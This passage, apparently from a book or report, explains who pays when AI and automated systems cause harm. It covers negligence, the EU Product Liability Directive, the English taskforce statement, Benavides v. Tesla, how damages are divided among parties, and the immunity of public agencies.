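Neither dispatcher deserves punishment, but small changes to the facts would alter that. If the transcript had mentioned the man's arm and the first dispatcher had been watching a film instead of reading it, the dispatcher would deserve discipline and perhaps prosecution. If the dispatcher had skipped the transcript to meet a target for calls closed per hour, the manager who set the target would deserve much of the blame. The second dispatcher would deserve discipline if they had moved the woman down because she phoned often and was "probably exaggerating", without reading what she had said this time.

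An agency may treat a mistaken override differently from a wrong ranking that staff accepted, because its software logs every override, while accepting a ranking looks like routine work. Suppose a dispatcher overrides 50 rankings a year, and 35 of those changes help the caller who needs help most. If the agency punishes the 15 mistakes and never reviews the wrong rankings that staff accepted, the dispatcher's safest course is to stop overriding, which would prevent the 15 mistakes but also lose the 35 helpful changes.

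## Deciding who pays for the harm

Neither of those dispatchers deserves punishment, but two people are dead, and their families may also have lost an income. Whether the families receive compensation is a separate question that depends on which legal route they can use, what they can prove, and whether the party that owes the money can pay it.

### What the injured person has to prove

Suppose a delivery van with Level 2 driver assistance hits a cyclist. Four routes to compensation are common, and more than one can apply to the same crash.

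| Route | Who pays | What the cyclist must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone who was careless, such as the driver, the delivery company or the developer | That party owed the cyclist a duty of care, took less care than it reasonably should have, and so caused foreseeable harm |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or parts supplier | The van or its software was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
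| Vicarious liability | The driver's employer | The driver was negligent while doing the job |
| Strict liability | Whoever the law names, such as the vehicle's keeper in Germany | The vehicle caused the harm |

Product liability is usually strict, which means the cyclist doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. But a court still has to decide how safe the van should have been, so the trial may involve many of the same questions as a negligence case.

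In negligence, the hard part is deciding how much care is enough. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Courts seldom do the sum, and it requires putting a price on a life, but it explains what they are weighing.

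Suppose a private ambulance company uses a call-ranking system. Paying someone to phone back callers who have waited too long would cost €30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a death by two percentage points. If a death is valued as a €3 million loss, this precaution prevents an expected €60,000 of harm a year, so the company is negligent if it doesn't take it. A second person would cost another €30,000 but cut the chance by only another half a percentage point, preventing an expected €15,000 of harm, so the company can reasonably do without one.

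If a caller then dies and only the second person would have saved them, the family gets nothing under negligence law. Under strict liability the company would pay, but it still wouldn't hire the second person, because paying an occasional claim is cheaper. Strict liability therefore changes who bears the remaining losses more than how careful a company is. It also makes every extra call or mile more expensive, which gives the company a reason to consider how much to use the system.

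In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that if an automated car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software. Lawyers often worry that nobody can prove what went wrong inside an AI system, but she thinks this matters less than people assume. Her reasoning works for mistakes anyone can recognise. When a system ranks an emergency call fourth instead of first, the error is much less obvious, and the victim's family will need the system's logs and error rates.

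### The English statement of July 2026

Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted a legal statement on these questions for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. It covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. The statement isn't binding, but few AI cases have reached the courts, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consult it (*AI and liability*, 2026).

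SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) considers existing law flexible enough to cover AI without a separate liability regime. The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous" and thinks this autonomy creates legal uncertainty because outputs are hard to predict, the reasoning is opaque and users have limited control.

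Firms in a supply chain can divide the risk among themselves by contract as they like, and the involvement of AI creates no special difficulty. People outside these contracts, such as a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, mostly have to rely on negligence. Whittaker, who was in the group of experts that advised the drafters, summarises how they expect that to work in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. A careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and so will the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable if the harm came from a use that it couldn't foresee or that somebody else hadn't tested enough. If a product that ranks emergency calls misjudges a stroke, the family therefore has a better claim against the firm that sold the product than against the supplier of the underlying language model.

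Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* interprets the statement to mean that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without human involvement. That is broadly right, but the key sentence refers to "a developer and/or deployer", and much depends on how closely somebody supervised the system or should have. A deployer who switches off a recommended approval step can't count on the system's autonomy to shift liability to the developer.

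Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. If software was driving a company's van when it injured a cyclist, there is no careless driver for the company to answer for. Unless a special law applies, the cyclist would have to show that some other person was careless or that a product was defective.

The gap is smaller where a duty is "non-delegable", meaning that a party can give the work to somebody else but remains responsible for the result. Hospitals owe patients such a duty, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work. The drafters think a hospital would probably be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it chose the tool carefully. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the hospital could then ask the developer to contribute under a 1978 Act. But these duties are rare, according to *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin,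 2026), so most deployers can defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable care.

The final version of the statement also covers harms with many causes. Normally a claimant must show that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defendant's breach. Suppose four firms each delay an ambulance by five minutes, and the patient would have survived a delay of ten minutes but not of 15. If any one firm had avoided its mistake, the ambulance would still have been 15 minutes late and the patient would still have died, so each firm could deny causing the death. A court might instead ask whether each firm "materially contributed" to the harm. The drafters see no reason in principle why this approach couldn't apply to AI.

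A victim's own carelessness reduces the payment but never cancels it. In the drafters' example, someone follows an AI's driving route despite knowing that it passes serious hazards another route would avoid.

Product liability is the weakest part of English law here. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable, but probably only for physical goods. A van with faulty driving software is covered, while a flood-forecasting program that runs on the county's own computers probably isn't. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the point.

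### The EU's new product rules

The EU has closed that gap with its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects regardless of fault, and according to the law firm Covington (2025) it also covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which gives the corrected start date, the rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

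An injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but gets help with the proof. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also order the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is several gigabytes of sensor data. The court will presume that the product was defective if:

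- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that the defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*.

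A company can't disclose what it never recorded, so the duty to disclose could reward poor record-keeping. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by counting the lack of a legally required logging function as a safety breach. For driver assistance and high-risk AI, the rules on what a system must record therefore affect who wins a lawsuit as well as what investigators can find out.

If the victim was also at fault, a court can reduce the payment or refuse it. But if somebody else was at fault too, such as a driver on the phone, the manufacturer still owes an injured bystander the full amount and has to recover the driver's share itself. A contract can't take away the victim's rights under the directive.

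The directive is poorly suited to claims against deployers, because a robotaxi operator or ambulance company that only uses a system isn't its manufacturer. A deployer that substantially modifies a system, however, can become liable as if it were. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume a causal link in negligence claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Someone who blames a deployer's poor staffing or training therefore still has to rely on ordinary national law.

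National governments had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law, and most were running late. In August, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, that had done nothing visible. A victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company before the national law exists, so someone hurt by a new product in a country that misses the deadline may have to use the old rules, which judges interpret in line with the new ones where they can.

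The national laws will also differ. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland doesn't allow this defence, which matters for AI because developers will often say that nobody could have predicted a failure. Finland and Sweden have also drafted an easier test for the presumption about technical complexity, and a court may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

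### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American case shows that who pays depends heavily on the evidence and on how the law divides damages. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from work in Florida using Autopilot, a Level 2 feature. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he was on the phone trying to book a flight, dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

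McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family for an undisclosed sum. Their case against Tesla rested mainly on two design choices. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without cross traffic, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The car's checks on his attention were also easy to get around. If he ignored enough warnings, Autopilot switched off, but he could get it back by putting the car into park and then into drive. This had happened 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, including once on that trip.

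In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, and put the loss at about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). Tesla owed only its own share, $19.5 million to the Benavides estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The victims can't collect any of McGee's share, about $86 million, from Tesla. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Under the EU's directive, Tesla would have owed the victims the whole loss but no punitive damages, and would have had to pursue McGee itself for his share.

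Earlier plaintiffs in Autopilot cases were mostly drivers or their families. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that this matters because, in most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have collected nothing.

The plaintiffs started asking for crash data in May 2023, long before the trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The car had sent Tesla a "snapshot" of what its sensors detected, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had never received one. In 2024 they got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the snapshot and proof that it had reached Tesla. The company then accepted that the data had been on its servers all along, but called its failure to find it a reasonable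 mistake because a search for the car's identifiers had turned up nothing.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that an outside hacker found the data within minutes. A Tesla engineer's testimony indicated that somebody at the company had probably deleted the central copy. The plaintiffs wanted the judge, Beth Bloom, to punish Tesla by treating the defect as proven. She didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made Tesla repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

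The data helped both sides. It showed that the car detected the parked vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee could have reacted if he had been looking at the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the car never warned him the road was ending.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the case as pending in August.

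The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and trade groups for insurers and technology companies attack the verdict against Tesla in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that making Tesla pay because it added one safety feature but not three more is an "innovation tax". McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system.

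The argument is strongest on automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane, because a car that brakes for false alarms can cause crashes. It is weaker on the other two features the plaintiffs wanted, limits on where Autopilot works and a camera to watch the driver. General Motors had been selling a system with both since 2017, though only on one Cadillac model. A longer lockout after repeated warnings would have been cheaper still because it needed only a software change, so B in Hand's formula was tiny. It is less certain that the lockout would have prevented this crash, and the jury had to rely on an expert's opinion.

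The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That isn't a good reason by itself, because a party can cause a third of a harm and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The size of the award is harder to defend. Florida, backed by Alabama and Georgia, argues that state law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, and the award against Tesla is nearly five times its share of the compensation. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the two sides also agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times compensation, but they disagree about what that meant. If the limit is based on Tesla's share, the total Tesla owes falls to about $172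 million. If it is based on the whole $129 million in compensation, the limit on punitive damages is $387 million and the award stands.

### Dividing a loss of €10 million

The rule for dividing damages among those at fault can matter as much as the finding of fault. In a hypothetical case, a car-sharing firm rents out cars with Level 2 driver assistance, and one of them hits a cyclist, who needs lifelong care costing €10 million. A court assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, whose software missed the bicycle, 30 percent to the firm, which hadn't installed a safety update, and 20 percent to the driver, a customer who was reading a message. This example ignores insurance and assumes that the developer and the driver can pay.

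| Amounts in millions of euros | Developer | Car-sharing firm | Driver | Cyclist receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, everyone can pay | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Separate shares, the firm is insolvent | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Joint liability, the firm is insolvent | 7.14 | 0 | 2.86 | 10 |
| The firm has indemnified the developer, everyone can pay | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The same indemnity, capped at €1 million | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

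With separate shares, each party owes only its own part, so the firm's insolvency costs the cyclist €3 million. Under joint liability, the cyclist can demand the full €10 million from any of them and would probably choose the developer. The developer then recovers what it can from the driver. In the table, the developer and driver are assumed to split the missing €3 million in proportion to their fault, five parts to two. If the law instead leaves the shortfall with whoever paid first, the developer ends up with €8 million and the driver with €2 million.

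Somebody has to bear the €3 million, and the cyclist did nothing wrong. The developer chose to do business with the firm that made the mistake and could have insisted that it carry insurance. Making the developer pay for that mistake may still seem unfair, but the objection has more force when a party with 5 percent of the fault pays nearly everything because it is the only one with money. Texas avoids that by imposing joint liability in most cases only on defendants with more than 50 percent of the fault. The developer here would fall just short of that threshold.

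The indemnity makes the car-sharing firm cover the developer's €5 million but doesn't affect what the cyclist can claim. If the firm is insolvent, the indemnity is worthless and the developer has to pay €5 million or €7.14 million, depending on the rule.

If the driver had been the firm's employee, vicarious liability would have made the firm owe the driver's 20 percent as well, for a total of €5 million. Under separate shares, the firm's insolvency would then have been even worse for the cyclist.

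### Five ways to arrange payment

Lawmakers can choose among several schemes, and most countries mix them.

| Scheme | Incentive to prevent harm | Speed | If the party at fault can't pay | Effect on innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault only | Good where carelessness is easy to prove | Often years | The victim usually loses | Cheapest for careful developers |
| Strict developer liability | Strong for design, weak for how others use the system | Faster, unless the defect is in dispute | The victim loses unless the developer has insurance | Raises prices; hardest on small developers |
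| Operator liability | Strong for maintenance, staffing and where the system runs | Faster, because the victim knows whom to claim from | Compulsory insurance can pay | May put off small deployers |
| Insurer pays first, then recovers | Depends on whether the insurer pursues whoever was at fault | Fast | The insurer pays | Turns a rare huge claim into a predictable premium |
| Compensation fund | Weak, unless safer companies pay less into it | Fast | The fund pays | Cheap for developers, but safe ones subsidise risky ones |

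Tesla's supporters favour a rule close to fault-only liability, because they fear that large awards will keep safety features off the market. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. That depends on whether victims can afford to sue. The Benavides family sued Tesla in 2021, nearly went to trial without the most important data, and may still lose on appeal.

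The EU has chosen strict liability for developers. Calabresi's idea that the "cheapest cost avoider" should be liable supports this choice where the main risk is a design flaw that the developer could fix once for every customer. Lior thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, while the companies that host and deploy their models bear a share.

Germany's road traffic law makes a vehicle's keeper pay for harm without proof of fault. If the car was driving itself, the keeper is liable for up to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries. When the developer could prevent accidents at a lower cost than the keeper, a robotaxi operator with thousands of cars can press it to do so through the price or the contract. A county or a family with one car lacks that leverage, so the party that pays may be unable to do anything about the cause.

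Britain's insurer-first rule comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured, authorised vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person, who has to prove only that the vehicle caused the harm. This replaces the protection that vicarious liability gives people hit by a human employee. The insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault, such as the developer. The injured person's own carelessness reduces the payment. The insurer can refuse to cover an owner who tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update, but it must still pay an injured bystander. The rule is untested in practice because Britain hasn't authorised any self-driving vehicles.

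In the car-sharing example, an insurer that paid first would give the cyclist €10 million within months and bear the €3 million shortfall itself. (The 2018 Act wouldn't apply, since a Level 2 car can't be authorised.) The weakness of this approach is that, after paying a €20,000 claim, an insurer may decide that recovering the money from the developer of the software isn't worth the effort. The developer would then have less reason to fix a flaw that causes many small crashes, and owners would pay for those crashes through their premiums. But unlike an individual victim, insurers handle thousands of claims and can charge more for models that crash more often. They need the vehicles' data to handle the claims and to set those premiums.

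A compensation fund separates payment from fault more than any other approach. New Zealand has paid people for accidental injuries since 1974, whoever caused them, and in return largely bars them from suing for compensation. The United States created a fund for vaccine injuries in the 1980s, financed by a tax on each dose, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The vaccine case is the best precedent for the claim that liability can hold back a useful technology, but it only partly matches AI. Regulators had approved each vaccine for a known purpose, while a deployer can use a general-purpose model for something nobody has tested.

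The insurer-first scheme seems the best of the five for self-driving vehicles, provided that insurers get the crash data and a right to recover their payouts from developers. Motor insurance is already compulsory in most countries, so the scheme needs no new institution, and victims don't have to wait while companies argue about software. Flood forecasting and call ranking have no comparable insurance system.

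### When the deployer is a public agency

A disaster agency may owe nothing even if its decision caused the harm. American federal law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but makes an exception for "discretionary" choices, which involve judgment about public policy. Most states have similar rules. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that this exception protected the Army Corps of Engineers from liability for its delay in reinforcing a shipping channel that helped flood the New Orleans area during Hurricane Katrina.

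The rule keeps judges from second-guessing how elected bodies spend limited money. It also protects people who must choose quickly between bad options. If the fire commander sends the only free engine to the care home and the hamlet burns, a jury hearing the hamlet's lawsuit would have to make that choice again with hindsight. Fear of such lawsuits could lead an officer to issue so many warnings that residents stop listening.

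Immunity usually doesn't cover a failure to follow a fixed instruction, because the instruction leaves no policy choice to make. In the missed flood warning, the county's decision to warn at a 10 percent probability would probably be immune. Skipping a software update probably wouldn't be if a county rule required staff to install every update within a month. Good oversight needs written triggers and deadlines, but each one gives victims grounds to sue if staff miss it, so a county's lawyer might prefer to keep the procedures vague. A state could remove the incentive to be vague by protecting agencies that publish a plan and follow it, and by allowing claims up to a fixed limit when they don't.

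English law reaches similar results through different rules. Public bodies generally have no duty in negligence to rescue people from harm they didn't cause. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance service that had accepted an emergency call was liable for arriving late without good reason. But in *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the police owed no duty in negligence to a woman who was murdered after they gave her emergency call too low a priority, though her family could still bring a human rights claim. The taskforce's statement doesn't cover public authorities' use of AI, so it doesn't settle how these rules apply to an AI that ranks calls.

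Victims can still claim against the developer, which doesn't automatically share the agency's immunity. American contractors sometimes have a defence, though, if they built exactly what the government specified. The family in the flood case would have a strong claim, because the developer knew that its model hid missing data and described the repair as "display improvements". But immunity, like insolvency, can reduce what victims collect. If an immune county has 30 percent of the fault and each party owes only its own share, the family collects 70 percent of its loss. Under the EU's directive, the developer would owe the full loss.

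If there is no private company to sue, victims must rely on their own insurance, charity and disaster aid. Disaster aid is meant for urgent needs and seldom comes close to covering the cost of a death or a serious injury. A county that is immune from lawsuits can still choose to compensate victims. When its board approves an automatic siren or a default flood warning, it could also set aside money for people harmed by a failure, and publish what they would have to show to receive it.
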